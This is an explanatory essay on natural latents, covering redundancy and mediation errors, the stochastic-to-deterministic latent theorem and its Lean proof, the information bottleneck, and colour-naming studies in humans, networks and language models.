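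Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, point out that any two observables have a latent whose largest error is at most the smallest of I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1). A constant achieves this bound if I(X1; X2) is the smallest, and a copy of one observable does otherwise. For the noisy bits, the bound is highest, at about half a bit, when they disagree 11 per cent of the time. The best latent can have a much smaller error than the bound. In the running example, all three quantities equal 1 bit, but S has no error.

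### Gas temperature and the bias of a die

Wentworth and Lorell's gas and die examples are approximate versions of the block structure. For the gas, the approximate constraint is that temperature estimates from any two chunks almost always nearly agree. Chunks that are not too close together have almost nothing else in common, because molecular motion is chaotic.

For the die, the constraint is that two large batches of rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. In their 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell claim only that either of two batches of 1,000 rolls gives the bias "to reasonable precision". The qualification is necessary because the two estimates generally aren't identical.

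A coin with an unknown bias shows how large the resulting error is. After 1,000 flips, we know the bias to within some margin, and another 1,000 flips narrow that margin by a factor of √2. The second batch therefore adds log2(√2), or half a bit, of information about the bias, so the bias has a loose redundancy error of about half a bit for each batch. Larger batches don't reduce this error, since going from one million flips to two million also narrows the margin by √2. The error for a die is about 2.5 bits, half a bit for each of its five free probabilities (the sixth follows from the others).

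Batches with more flips do share more information. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and two batches of a million share about 8.9. The bias is therefore a better natural latent for larger batches only in the sense that the same half-bit is a smaller fraction of what the batches share. For two chunks of gas, that fraction is very small. A chunk of 10^20 molecules determines the temperature to roughly one part in 10^10, so if we initially know only the temperature's rough size, two such chunks share about 33 bits. Learners who estimated the temperature from different chunks would agree on it to about the last binary digit that either could measure.

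*Approximate Natural Latents have Exact Prices* treats this kind of case exactly, for two observables that follow a joint bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution with correlation ρ. K is zero for any correlation short of perfect. An exact mediator must have a loose redundancy error of at least ½ log2(1 + ρ) bits for each observable, on average, and this approaches half a bit as the observables become almost identical. Tolerating some mediation error lowers the floor to

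½ log2((1 + ρ) / (1 + r)),

where r is the correlation at which two Gaussian variables would have mutual information equal to the mediation error we tolerate. When ρ is very close to 1, the best balance is at r = 1/2, where all three errors are about 0.21 bits. No latent can make them all smaller than that, however closely the observables agree.

*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* presents the link between this trade-off and Wyner's measure as general, but it presents the Gaussian curve more tentatively as a guide to other distributions. The coin example suggests that the curve applies to at least one large family of them, since estimates from large batches of data usually have nearly Gaussian errors.

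Under the strict definition of redundancy, the learner has to round the bias, because neither batch can determine it exactly. Coarser rounding makes the latent easier to determine from either batch but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained. For batches of 1,000 flips, rounding the bias to the nearest tenth gives a redundancy error of about 0.3 bits, mostly from biases near the boundary between two rounded values. It also leaves unexplained about 0.9 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share. These figures come from a normal approximation, but they are accurate enough to show that the rounded bias is only a fair approximation.

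An estimate of the die's bias can become a worse shared variable if it has more digits than the data support. Suppose each roll is a separate observable, and a learner records the exact frequency of each face over all the rolls. Those frequencies, together with all the rolls except one, determine the missing roll, so the rolls are far from independent given the frequencies. The other rolls also don't determine the frequencies, because the missing roll could have been any face. Wentworth and Lorell use this case in *The Math* to show that the small uncertainty in an estimate of the bias is essential. The last digits of the exact frequencies contain information about particular rolls that the other rolls don't share.

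### Slow variables in a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Some chains have two timescales, so that after a suitable number of steps T, one part of the state has almost certainly stayed the same while the rest is thoroughly mixed. Wentworth and Lorell expect the unchanged part to be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later. Either state is enough to determine it, and nothing else about the first state helps predict the later one.

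Suppose a fly moves at random around two equal rooms joined by a small gap. After a minute, its position within a room is almost independent of where in that room it started, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of being in the other room. The room it started in is therefore an approximate natural latent between its starting position and its position a minute later. The latent's redundancy error is 0.081 bits, by the same calculation as for the noisy bits.

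Whether the room is a useful concept depends on how far ahead the learner has to predict. After a second, the fly is still near where it started, so the room leaves much of the dependence between the two positions unexplained. After a day, the fly is about equally likely to be in either room wherever it started, so its first position doesn't help predict its second. A learner that had to predict the fly's position a minute ahead would find the concept of a room useful, but one that only ever had to predict it a day ahead would not.

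### Why two flips are too few

*The Math* concludes that two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because two flips are not enough to identify the bias. If every bias is equally likely, the flips differ one time in three, as in the fourth row of the table above. They share only 0.082 bits of information, but any latent that fully explains this shared information must carry at least 0.430 bits about the flips, more than five times as much.

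A constant, however, would look like a good natural latent for the two flips if we judged it by its errors alone. Its redundancy error is zero and its mediation error is 0.082 bits, yet it explains none of the 0.082 bits that the flips share. When the bits disagree 1 per cent of the time, X1 has a redundancy error almost equal to that mediation error, but it explains all of the 0.919 bits shared in that case. A small error therefore doesn't show that a useful shared concept exists. Even a constant, which nobody would call a concept, will always have small errors when two observables share little information.

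### Latents that contain noise

The two definitions of redundancy give two kinds of natural latent. A deterministic natural latent meets the strict definition, which requires H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) to be small. A stochastic natural latent need only meet the loose definition, which requires I(Λ; X1 | X2) and I(Λ; X2 | X1) to be small. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because once one observable is known, the other can't add more information about the latent than the uncertainty that remains.

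The simplest stochastic natural latent that is not deterministic is S together with the result of an unrelated coin flip. Each report reveals S, but neither reveals the coin. A reader gives a less artificial example in the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Suppose your bathroom mirror fogs and you get goose pimples below the same temperature. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror gives you almost no information about your skin, and if you have seen the mirror, looking at your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but both reveal whether it is below the threshold, and this yes-or-no variable is a deterministic natural latent.

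In the exact case, every stochastic natural latent contains a deterministic one. If both observables give the same information about Λ, then for every possible pair of values, the probabilities for Λ given X1 must match those given X2. These probabilities must therefore be the same throughout each connected component of the graph, so the observables can affect Λ only through the name of the component. That name is a redund, so Λ, as a mediator, determines it. Anything else in Λ is noise unrelated to the observables, and removing it leaves a deterministic natural latent. This also settles an earlier point, because if C equals the mutual information, the most economical mediator has no loose redundancy error, so an exact natural latent exists.

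Wentworth and Lorell wanted the same result for approximate latents, partly for practical reasons. A stochastic natural latent is relatively easy to look for in a dataset, because one can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If the result held, every such trio would point to some nearly deterministic constraint that researchers could look for.

### The failed proof and the machine-checked one

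In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, and in August they announced one of their own. It started by resampling the latent, which means drawing a new value of Λ from its distribution given X1 alone. One of the loose redundancy errors is then exactly zero, because X2 adds no information about the new value once X1 is known. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had already proved that resampling could increase the other errors only by a small factor. The rest of the proof improved the resampled latent until no error could fall without another rising, then merged values that had the same implications for the observables. The result was a function of the observables, with total error at most nine times the original.

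Gillen and Harwood had planned to try for the prize themselves. When the announcement closed the competition, they worked through the proof instead, and after about 20 hours they found that the resampling step was wrong. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that the step could increase the errors by an unlimited factor. The theorem might still have been true, but the proof could not be repaired.

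At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved the resampling step for a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. KL divergence can be very large when the assumed distribution gives a low probability to something that often happens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it never exceeds 1 bit. Its square root also behaves like a distance, so going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. Under this measure, resampling leaves one redundancy error at zero and each of the others at no more than five times the sum of the original three. Lorell was unsure whether the change of measure was justified, and the result did not settle the question for KL divergence.

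In January 2026, Gillen and Harwood reported strong numerical evidence that the original conjecture was true. They compared the smallest total error of any latent with the smallest total error of a deterministic one. For two fair bits, the deterministic minimum was at most about 1.82 times the overall minimum, and they came close to proving this. Their searches over other pairs of bits, and over observables with three values each, found no reliable case with a higher ratio. They also tried to use the ceiling from constants and copies by showing that a stochastic latent's error could not be far below it. A reader pointed out that this fails in cases like the running example, where the ceiling is 1 bit and the best latent has no error, so it could not work in general.

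Lorell announced a proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. The notice in the forum edition of the 2025 paper that describes the problem as open is therefore out of date. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. It establishes that there is a constant c such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the observables has

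total deterministic error ≤ c × total stochastic error of any latent.

Each total is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors of the relevant kind. The constant c does not depend on the observables or on how many values they can take, and Lorell's proof gives c = 1771. He said the proof was unfit to write out in prose, and it has not yet led to an explanation of why the theorem is true.

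The main risk with a machine-checked proof is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Before Lorell's announcement, one reader had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture by hand. Lorell's proof, with a small amount of connecting code, also proves that version. The reader checked it with a tool designed to catch attempts to cheat the standard checker. This is good evidence that the theorem with c = 1771 is correct.

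Contributors have since reported smaller constants, first 698 and then 96, each with a Lean proof. A language model re-ran the proof of 698 from a clean copy and reported that it passed, but the public discussion records no separate check of 96. Another Lean file gives a lower bound of about 1.948 on the constant, also without a reported independent check. If that bound is right, the earlier numerical searches missed the worst cases. A further Lean proof covers any number of observables, under both strong and weak redundancy, with a constant that grows with that number. Its author has checked the definitions and statements.

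The theorem limits the total error because a stronger version, with a separate limit on the mediation error, is false. For the bits that disagree 1 per cent of the time, a latent that reveals X1 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise reveals nothing has a mediation error of 0.910 bits and a loose redundancy error of 0.0008 bits. A deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger can't be constant, since a constant has a mediation error of 0.919 bits. Any non-constant function of the two bits has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.081 bits, a hundred times the first latent's loose redundancy error. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of revealing X1 approaches zero.

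Even a constant of 96 is too large to be useful in most of the cases above. For the bits that disagree 1 per cent of the time, the mediator U has a total stochastic error of 0.070 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 6.8 bits. But a constant latent has a total error of only 0.919 bits, and using X1 as the latent gives 0.081 bits. In general, the guarantee improves on a constant latent only if the stochastic error is less than about 1 per cent of the information the observables share. If the true value of c is close to 2, as the numerical evidence suggests, this threshold would be about half of the shared information.

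## The minimality argument: limited bandwidth

If a natural latent exists, learners could share it, but they also need a reason to use it. The first reason Wentworth and Lorell suggest is a bandwidth limit, a cap on how much information can pass through some stage of a system, such as a small memory or a short message. If a learner has to predict one observable from another, and the limited stage has just enough room for the best possible prediction, then an exact natural latent is the only variable that fits. The argument is weaker when the stage can carry more or less information than that, and many learners have no obvious stage with such a limit.

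### What the narrow stage must let through

Suppose a learner sees X1, encodes it as Z, and must predict X2 from Z alone. Encoding can lose information about X2 but can't add any, so I(Z; X2) is at most I(X1; X2). If the encoding loses none, Z is a **sufficient statistic** of X1 for predicting X2. Once we know Z, X1 gives no further information about X2. The two observables are therefore independent given Z, so every sufficient statistic is a mediator.

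The **minimal sufficient statistic** is the coarsest summary of X1 that preserves the prediction of X2. To find it, we merge all values of X1 that imply the same probabilities for X2. In the running example, reports 00 and 01 both imply that X2 is equally likely to be 00 or 01, so we merge them. We merge 10 and 11 for the same reason. The resulting summary is S, which has two values. Merging these two groups would mix different predictions, so every sufficient statistic has to keep them apart and therefore determines S.

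The same thing happens whenever an exact natural latent Λ exists. Two values of X1 with the same Λ give the same prediction, because X1 adds nothing about X2 once we know Λ. Two values with different Λ give different predictions, because X2 reveals Λ, so no value of X2 is possible under both. Merging the values of X1 that give the same prediction is therefore the same as merging those with the same Λ. The argument also works in the other direction, so a learner that sees X2 and must predict X1 also ends up with Λ.

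Conversely, if the summaries for the two directions are the same variable, that variable can be computed from either observable and mediates between them, so it is a natural latent. Learners that predict in opposite directions therefore agree exactly only if an exact natural latent exists. If X1 and X2 are bits that differ 1 per cent of the time, X1 = 0 and X1 = 1 give different predictions of X2, so the minimal summary of X1 is X1 itself. Likewise, the minimal summary of X2 is X2. The two learners' variables therefore differ 1 per cent of the time.

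Two learners that predict in the same direction will agree even without a natural latent. If both compress X1 as far as they can while still predicting X2 as well as possible, they arrive at the same summary whatever the observables are. Natural latents matter for learners that see different parts of the world.

It is unreasonable to require a learner with limited capacity to preserve the whole prediction. Suppose the second digits of the two reports, A and B, agree 50.1 per cent of the time instead of exactly half. All four values of X1 now imply slightly different predictions, so the minimal sufficient statistic grows from S, which takes 1 bit, to the whole of X1, which takes 2. The extra bit improves the prediction of X2 by only about three millionths of a bit, so a learner with limited capacity should drop it. To make this precise, we need a way to weigh the capacity a representation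 uses against how well it predicts X2.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed such a rule in 1999 and called it the **information bottleneck**. The learner chooses the encoding Z that minimises

I(X1; Z) − β I(Z; X2).

The first term is the information Z keeps about the input. In the second, β multiplies the information Z gives about the target. The number β sets how many more bits about the input the learner would keep to gain one bit about the target. When β is small, the best encoding is a constant. As β grows without limit, the learner keeps all the predictive information it can, and the best encoding approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

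In the running example, keeping S adds a penalty of 1 bit and a gain of 1 bit, while keeping A adds the same penalty and no gain. S is therefore the best encoding for every β above 1. When A and B agree 50.1 per cent of the time, S remains the best encoding until β reaches 250,000, and the learner should keep a trace of A only above that value. The tiny dependence that changed the minimal sufficient statistic therefore doesn't affect the best encoding unless β is very large. However, the objective penalizes only information about X1, so an encoding can include unrelated coin flips without penalty. A limit on the length of the message would exclude those as well.

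Because Z learns about X2 only through X1, it can't carry more bits about X2 than about X1. At best, it gains one bit about X2 for every bit it stores about X1. If it can keep up this rate all the way to I(X1; X2), an exact natural latent exists. The encoding at that point keeps all the information X1 has about X2, so it mediates, and it holds no information about X1 that X2 lacks, so it meets the loose redundancy condition. In the exact case, these two conditions together imply a deterministic natural latent. For most pairs of observables, the last bits about X2 each require storing more than one bit about X1. With the two bits that disagree 1 per cent of the time, the best encoding is a constant until β passes about 1.04. Above that, it is a noisy copy of the input that becomes more accurate as β grows but is not exact at any finite β.

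### Too much room and too little

With a two-bit channel in the running example, a learner loses nothing by sending all of X1, so it may keep A. A learner that predicts in the other direction may keep B. Both encodings determine S because both mediate, but S may be hard to find in them, as it was in Bob's two-digit code. With a one-bit channel, each learner has to send either S or 1 − S. A tight limit therefore forces learners to represent S explicitly, while the theorem about mediators guarantees only that their encodings determine S.

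Too little bandwidth can be worse than too much. If S takes four equally likely values, 1 to 4, and a learner has only one bit, the best it can do is divide the values into two pairs. There are three ways to do this: {1, 2} and {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each gives exactly 1 bit about X2, while separating one value from the other three would give only 0.81 bits. If one learner uses the first pairing and another uses the second, their codes share no information, even though both are optimal for the same world and the same limit. When the first learner's bit shows that S is 1 or 2, for example, the second learner's bit is still equally likely to have either value.

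Unequal probabilities can break such ties, though not always in a helpful way. If the four values have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the best code pairs the most common value with the rarest and gives 1 bit. The other two pairings give 0.97 and 0.88 bits. A learner could easily settle for the second best, and even the best pairing produces strange categories, since the members of each may have nothing in common except that their probabilities add up to a half. Sensible categories are more likely if some mistakes are worse than others. If confusing 1 with 2 matters less than confusing 1 with 4, grouping neighbours is clearly best.

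The form of the limit also matters. If it caps only the average information in a message, a learner could send the exact value of S half the time and a blank the other half. That also averages 1 bit, and two learners that did this would agree whenever neither sent a blank.

### Learners that keep only what their task needs

A learner with plenty of capacity may still keep only a small part of a natural latent because its task doesn't require the rest. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, calls this objection "laziness". A thermostat set to 20 °C needs only one bit, whether the temperature is above or below 20 °C, and one set to 25 °C needs a different bit. In general, if a task depends only on some feature of X2, the minimal summary of X1 for that task is a function of the natural latent, but the reverse need not hold.

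The bacterium *E. coli*, which Wentworth discusses for another purpose in the AXRP interview, is a real example. To find sugar, it keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops and tumbles in a random new direction. The number of phosphate groups on certain surface molecules tracks the sugar outside, but if the concentration stays high, the number drifts back to its baseline. The cell therefore keeps information about the trend in concentration but not its level, and colonies gather around a sugar cube even though no cell has a concept of a sugar cube.

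Wentworth replies that an abstraction is natural if systems shaped by local selection pressures should tend to converge on it. This is a stronger condition than being useful to many agents, but a weaker one than being necessary for some tasks. In the interview he treats both natural selection and the training of neural networks as selection of this kind, and expects it to favour systems that use their resources efficiently. On this reading, a few lazy learners don't refute the hypothesis. But efficiency also makes learners lazy, since storing distinctions that never affect their success would waste resources.

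Having many different tasks protects better against laziness. Suppose the shared variable has 1,000 equally likely values, and each task is a yes-or-no question with a random answer for each value. With a probability above 99 per cent, 26 such questions are enough to distinguish all the values. A learner that had to answer all of them could store the 26 answers, which would take 26 bits, or the variable itself, which would take about 10. If storage is limited, it should store the variable, and so should another learner with a different set of 26 questions. Carol was in much the same position when she had to remember Alice's drawing without knowing what she would be asked. Real tasks aren't random, though. If all of a creature's tasks ignore the same distinction, adding more tasks like them won't make it worth storing.

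### Whether large networks have a narrow stage

It is hard to identify where a large neural network's capacity is limited. A language model represents each piece of a text by thousands of numbers at every layer, which could hold far more information than the text contains. If different inputs always produce different activations, however slight the difference, the activations determine the input, and the network has lost no information in the strict sense. Compression in such a network can only mean that the activations for different inputs move so close together that researchers can't distinguish them with a coarse measurement, so the amount of compression they find depends on how coarse the measurement is.

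Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky nevertheless argued in 2015 that training a deep network amounts to optimising an information bottleneck. They predicted that the network's representation would first gain information about the correct outputs, then lose irrelevant information about the inputs. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017, in simple networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Later work cast doubt on how general the finding was, as *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2019, Saxe and colleagues showed that the second phase can result from the type of non-linearity in the network, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that networks can generalise without the second phase.

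Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in language models. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through copies of OLMo2, an open family of models, saved at different points in training. To estimate information, they recorded how closely each activation pointed towards a fixed set of random directions, and computed entropies from the averages. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, information about the text that followed rose first. Information about the preceding text began to fall later, at about the time the models' prediction error levelled off. A model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the limit.

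If lack of room caused the compression, we would expect the smallest model to compress most, and it compressed least. The larger models seem to have compressed because they were capable of it. Across 47 open models, the ratio of output information to input information also correlated with performance on a set of benchmarks, at 0.52. This is consistent with compression being useful, but it doesn't show whether networks need it.

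Conklin and colleagues also found that finished models from several families clustered near the same point on the limit, and suggest that this means the models share a similar information structure. But learners can occupy the same point without sharing a structure. In the four-valued example, all three pairings keep 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the output, yet learners with different pairings have nothing in common. A model can also be close to the limit without having kept much information. Conklin and colleagues draw the limit as the line on which every bit kept about the input is also a bit about the output, and note that the true limit can be lower. In the running example, a copy of S that is wrong one time in ten lies exactly on that line, although it carries only about half a bit. They do say that each model compresses differently, and that their estimates are meant for comparing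 models on the same text, since the true entropies are very hard to measure.

### Colour names across languages

Language has a much more obvious narrow stage than a neural network does, because people see a particular shade but usually pass on only a word. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested whether colour vocabularies make good use of this narrow stage. Most of the data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and the rest were similar data for American English.

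In their model, a speaker thinks of a colour imprecisely, so the intended meaning is a probability distribution over the chips that look most like it. The speaker sends a word, and an ideal listener infers the distribution over colours that the word implies. A vocabulary's complexity is the information its words carry about the speaker's meaning, and its accuracy is the information they carry about the colour. These are the two terms of the information bottleneck.

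For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which it came closest to the theoretical limit, and compared it with the optimal artificial vocabulary for that β. They tested the model on languages they had not used to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour. These languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under a rival model that measures complexity by the number of common colour terms. On a scale where 0 means that two vocabularies divide up the colours identically, the real and optimal vocabularies were 0.18 apart, compared with 0.47 for the rival model. The journal version, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), concludes that efficient compression explains much of the variation across languages.

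Colour words leave out a great deal. Identifying one of 330 equally likely chips would take 8.4 bits, and real vocabularies are much closer to the simplest possible code than to the most detailed one. Colour naming is therefore a case of limited capacity, where optimal learners in the four-valued example could disagree completely. Colours differ from the values in that example because some look more alike than others, so grouping similar colours works better than grouping at random. People largely agree about which colours look alike because they have similar eyes. The study therefore supports a limited form of the argument, in which learners that perceive the same similarities and compress to the same degree form similar categories.

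This doesn't show that the colour categories are natural latents. Neighbouring shades blend into one another, so no deterministic constraint marks the boundary between blue and green, and the boundaries differ between languages with different values of β. Even when β is fixed, efficiency alone may not determine the categories. *The role of history in how efficient color names evolve* (2024), a report on research by Colin Twomey and colleagues, describes colour categories as the joint result of efficiency, what people need to communicate, and the history of each language.

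Similar results hold outside colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the same method to names for household objects and animals, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists further near-optimal systems, including personal pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense. These areas depend less directly on the eye, so they are better evidence that the principle is general.

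A near-optimal vocabulary could have arisen for reasons other than pressure on communication. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes ease of learning as a second explanation for features that word meanings share across languages. One proposed feature is that no language has a simple word meaning "an even number of". For colour, both pressures may be needed. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2024) reports neural network simulations in which communication combined with repeated learning by new generations produced efficient, human-like vocabularies more clearly than either process did alone.

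### Networks that invent colour words

Experimenters can widen or narrow the channel between artificial networks, which they can't do with human speech. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks on a guessing game. A Speaker network saw one of the 330 chips and sent one word from a vocabulary of 1,024. A Listener network then had to pick that chip from a pair. The networks were rewarded only for success in the game, but the 60 successful pairs developed vocabularies close to the theoretical limit. The complexity of these vocabularies, from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, was also within the human range.

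The size of the vocabulary can't explain this, since 1,024 words were enough to give every chip its own name. The task can't explain it either, because it rewarded a more informative code than the networks learned. In the hardest version of the game, the most successful pair used a code of 2.5 bits and was right 95 per cent of the time, while a code that Chaabouni and colleagues built by clustering the colours used 5.4 bits and was always right.

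Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that the vocabularies were simple because words are discrete. When they repeated the experiment with messages that could vary more smoothly during training, smoother messages led to more complex vocabularies, and the smoothest led to clearly less efficient ones too. Giving the Speaker more capacity made its vocabulary simpler, but only when the messages were discrete. In OLMo2, too, greater capacity went with more compression. However, the analysis covers only pairs that won at least 95 per cent of their games, and pairs with discrete messages failed more often.

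Kågebäck and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, also found that simple learners learn to divide up the colours in near-optimal ways. According to Chaabouni and colleagues, the complexity of the vocabulary depended on how much noise Kågebäck and colleagues added to the channel. Noise reduces the information a message can carry, so this is close to a direct test of a bandwidth limit.

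### Colour categories in language models

Language models could have picked up efficient colour words from human text. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tried to separate this imitation from a bias in the models themselves. They first asked 39 models to name the survey's chips in English. Many did badly, often making fewer distinctions than English speakers, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the human pattern.

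They then gave four of the better models made-up words in place of colour terms. Each chain began with 2 to 14 words assigned at random to the chips. A model saw a sample of these pairings, with each colour given only as a list of numerical "features", and then labelled all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The experiment closely followed an earlier one in which people passed invented colour words down a chain of learners. In that earlier experiment, the words came to resemble those of real languages.

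The models' vocabularies also became more efficient and more like human ones, approaching the theoretical limit after about four rounds. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three ended up with simpler systems. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that the task may require generalising from more examples than those three could handle, since the 14-word version had 84.

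The results are good evidence that the models did more than repeat English colour terms, but weaker evidence that they have a general bias towards compression. In the naming task, all the models struggled when given the colours in less common coordinates, even though those coordinates match human perception better. In another experiment, which used circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke, Gemini had difficulty when given the shapes as pairs of numbers, and formed compact categories only when it saw images. The result may therefore depend largely on similarity structure that the models learned from human descriptions of colour. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between them may not apply to current systems.

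Too much compression could also make machine concepts differ from human ones. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that language models' internal representations of words reproduce the boundaries of human categories but discard fine distinctions that people keep. A model might then classify robins and penguins as birds, as people do, but differ from people in how typical it rates each one.

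These experiments measure how efficient a vocabulary is, or how closely it resembles human ones. A direct test of the minimality argument would train many learners separately at each channel width and measure how much their codes have in common. In the four-valued example, agreement should peak at two bits, where learners would share everything. With one bit, two learners that chose their pairings at random would match a third of the time and otherwise share nothing. With three, learners that predicted in opposite directions and filled the third bit with private detail would share only two bits out of three. If agreement instead kept rising as the channel became narrower than the shared variable, something other than bandwidth, such as a shared sense of similarity, would have to be leading learners to the same code.

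## The maximality argument: information repeated across inputs

Wentworth and Lorell's second suggestion is that learners may form the same concepts because they need reliability. A learner that can't rely on any single input should track the largest variable repeated across all its inputs, which is the natural latent if one exists. However, smaller variables can be just as reliable, so the argument works only if the learner also gains from keeping as much of the repeated information as possible.

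### What survives the loss of an input

Suppose a learner in the running example receives either X1 = (S, A) or X2 = (S, B), without knowing in advance which. It can always answer a question about S, but it can't answer a question about A when it receives X2. In general, it can always answer a question only if the answer is a redund, meaning a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone. A natural latent determines every redund, so a learner that knows the latent's value can answer all such questions.

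Undetected errors are harder to handle than missing inputs. If both reports arrive and their first digits disagree, the learner can't tell which is wrong, so it can't rely even on S. A third report that also carried this digit would let it take a majority vote. The general rule, from the theory of error-correcting codes, is that a variable can be recovered after the loss of any one of n inputs if every set of n − 1 inputs determines it, but can be recovered after one undetected error only if every set of n − 2 inputs determines it.

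Neither requirement stops the learner from using private detail when it is available. It could use A whenever X1 arrives and switch to a different procedure when X2 arrives. It would then be robust without using any single variable every time. The main reason to expect a common variable is that separate procedures take a lot of resources. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) points out that when networks combine several kinds of data, K inputs have 2^K possible subsets, and training a separate network for each is impractical. Nine inputs, for example, have 512 subsets. A learner that turns every input into evidence about the same variable needs only one procedure per input. The maximality argument therefore also depends on limited resources, though in a different way from the minimality argument.

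### Why robustness is not enough

Any function of a redund is also a redund. If every chunk of a gas reveals the gas's temperature, every chunk also reveals whether the gas is above 50 °C. This yes-or-no variable is more robust than the temperature itself, because estimates from two chunks often differ in their last digits but fall on opposite sides of 50 °C only if the temperature is extremely close to it. Robustness therefore limits how much information a learner can rely on, but it doesn't give the learner a reason to use all of that information. When the inputs are noisy, robustness favours coarser variables, and the most robust variable is a constant.

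*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* separates the choice of a variable's size from the choice of its content. Among latents that are functions of the observables and have the same entropy, the sum of the latent's mutual information with each observable determines both the mediation error and the total redundancy error, and a higher sum means both are lower. Three latents with 1 bit of entropy in the running example show this pattern.

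| Latent | I(X1; Λ) + I(X2; Λ) | Mediation error (bits) | Sum of redundancy errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether A and B differ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two errors therefore conflict only over the size of the latent. A larger latent can have a higher redundancy error, and a learner under pressure only to be robust would have no reason to accept that. It also needs some pressure to be informative, such as having to answer many different questions.

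If learners keep as much repeated information as possible, they arrive at the same variable, because the largest redund is unique up to relabelling. Learners that keep less may have nothing in common. For example, if two learners paired the values of the previous section's four-valued S differently, their variables would both be perfectly robust but share no information. The laziness objection applies here too, since a more precise temperature is no use to a thermostat, however many chunks of gas it could be measured from.

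### Nine noisy sensors

The amount of information a learner can rely on also depends on how many inputs may fail at once. Suppose S is a fair bit, and each of nine sensors reports it with an independent 10 per cent chance of error. The readings are independent given S, so S mediates exactly, and only its redundancy remains to be checked.

Each reading is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so it multiplies the odds on the value it reports by 9. If six sensors report 1 and three report 0, the odds that S = 1 are 9^3, or 729 to 1. Averaging the remaining uncertainty over all possible readings gives these figures.

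| Sensors available | Uncertainty about S (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.078 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.005 |

We can check the last figure with a simple bound. A majority vote of nine sensors is wrong about 0.09 per cent of the time, and an event with that probability has an entropy of 0.01 bits. The full calculation gives about half as much because it also accounts for the size of the majority.

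S is therefore a poor redund in the strong sense, with an error of 0.469 bits, but a good one in the weak sense, with an error of 0.008 bits. A learner that occasionally loses one sensor has good reason to track S. A learner with only one sensor gains just 0.531 bits about S, and two such learners with different sensors would agree about its value only 82 per cent of the time. If we group the sensors into a set of four and a set of five, as Wentworth and Lorell do with rolls of a die, each set leaves at most 0.078 bits of uncertainty about S, so S is a fairly good redund even in the strong sense.

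A faulty sensor causes more voting errors than a missing one. If one of the nine sensors is missing and a coin toss settles ties, the vote is wrong 0.27 per cent of the time, compared with 0.50 per cent if all nine are present but one is always wrong.

### A target that no single input reveals

The argument fails when a learner needs a variable that depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose a staircase has a light switch at each end, and the light is on exactly when the switches are in different positions (the exclusive-or of the two). If the switches are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, a learner needs both positions to know whether the light is on, because either one alone gives no information about it.

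The largest redund over the two switches is a constant, so the maximality argument gives a learner no reason to track the light. The state of the light isn't a mediator either, because the switches are independent until we know whether the light is on, and then the position of one determines the position of the other. A learner that needs to know about the light must therefore use both switches and track a variable that meets neither condition for a natural latent.

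More data would not help a learner that could see only one switch. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves more generally that if the available evidence can't settle a question, there is a pair of cases on which every method that uses only that evidence has an error of at least one half, however large its training set.

The argument does work if the learner can also see the light directly, because any two of the three inputs then determine the third. The learner can recover the positions of both switches after losing any one input, although no single input reveals both. Together, the two positions form an exact natural latent under weak redundancy, with 2 bits of entropy, while the largest redund in the strong sense is still a constant.

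### How training makes learners tolerate missing inputs

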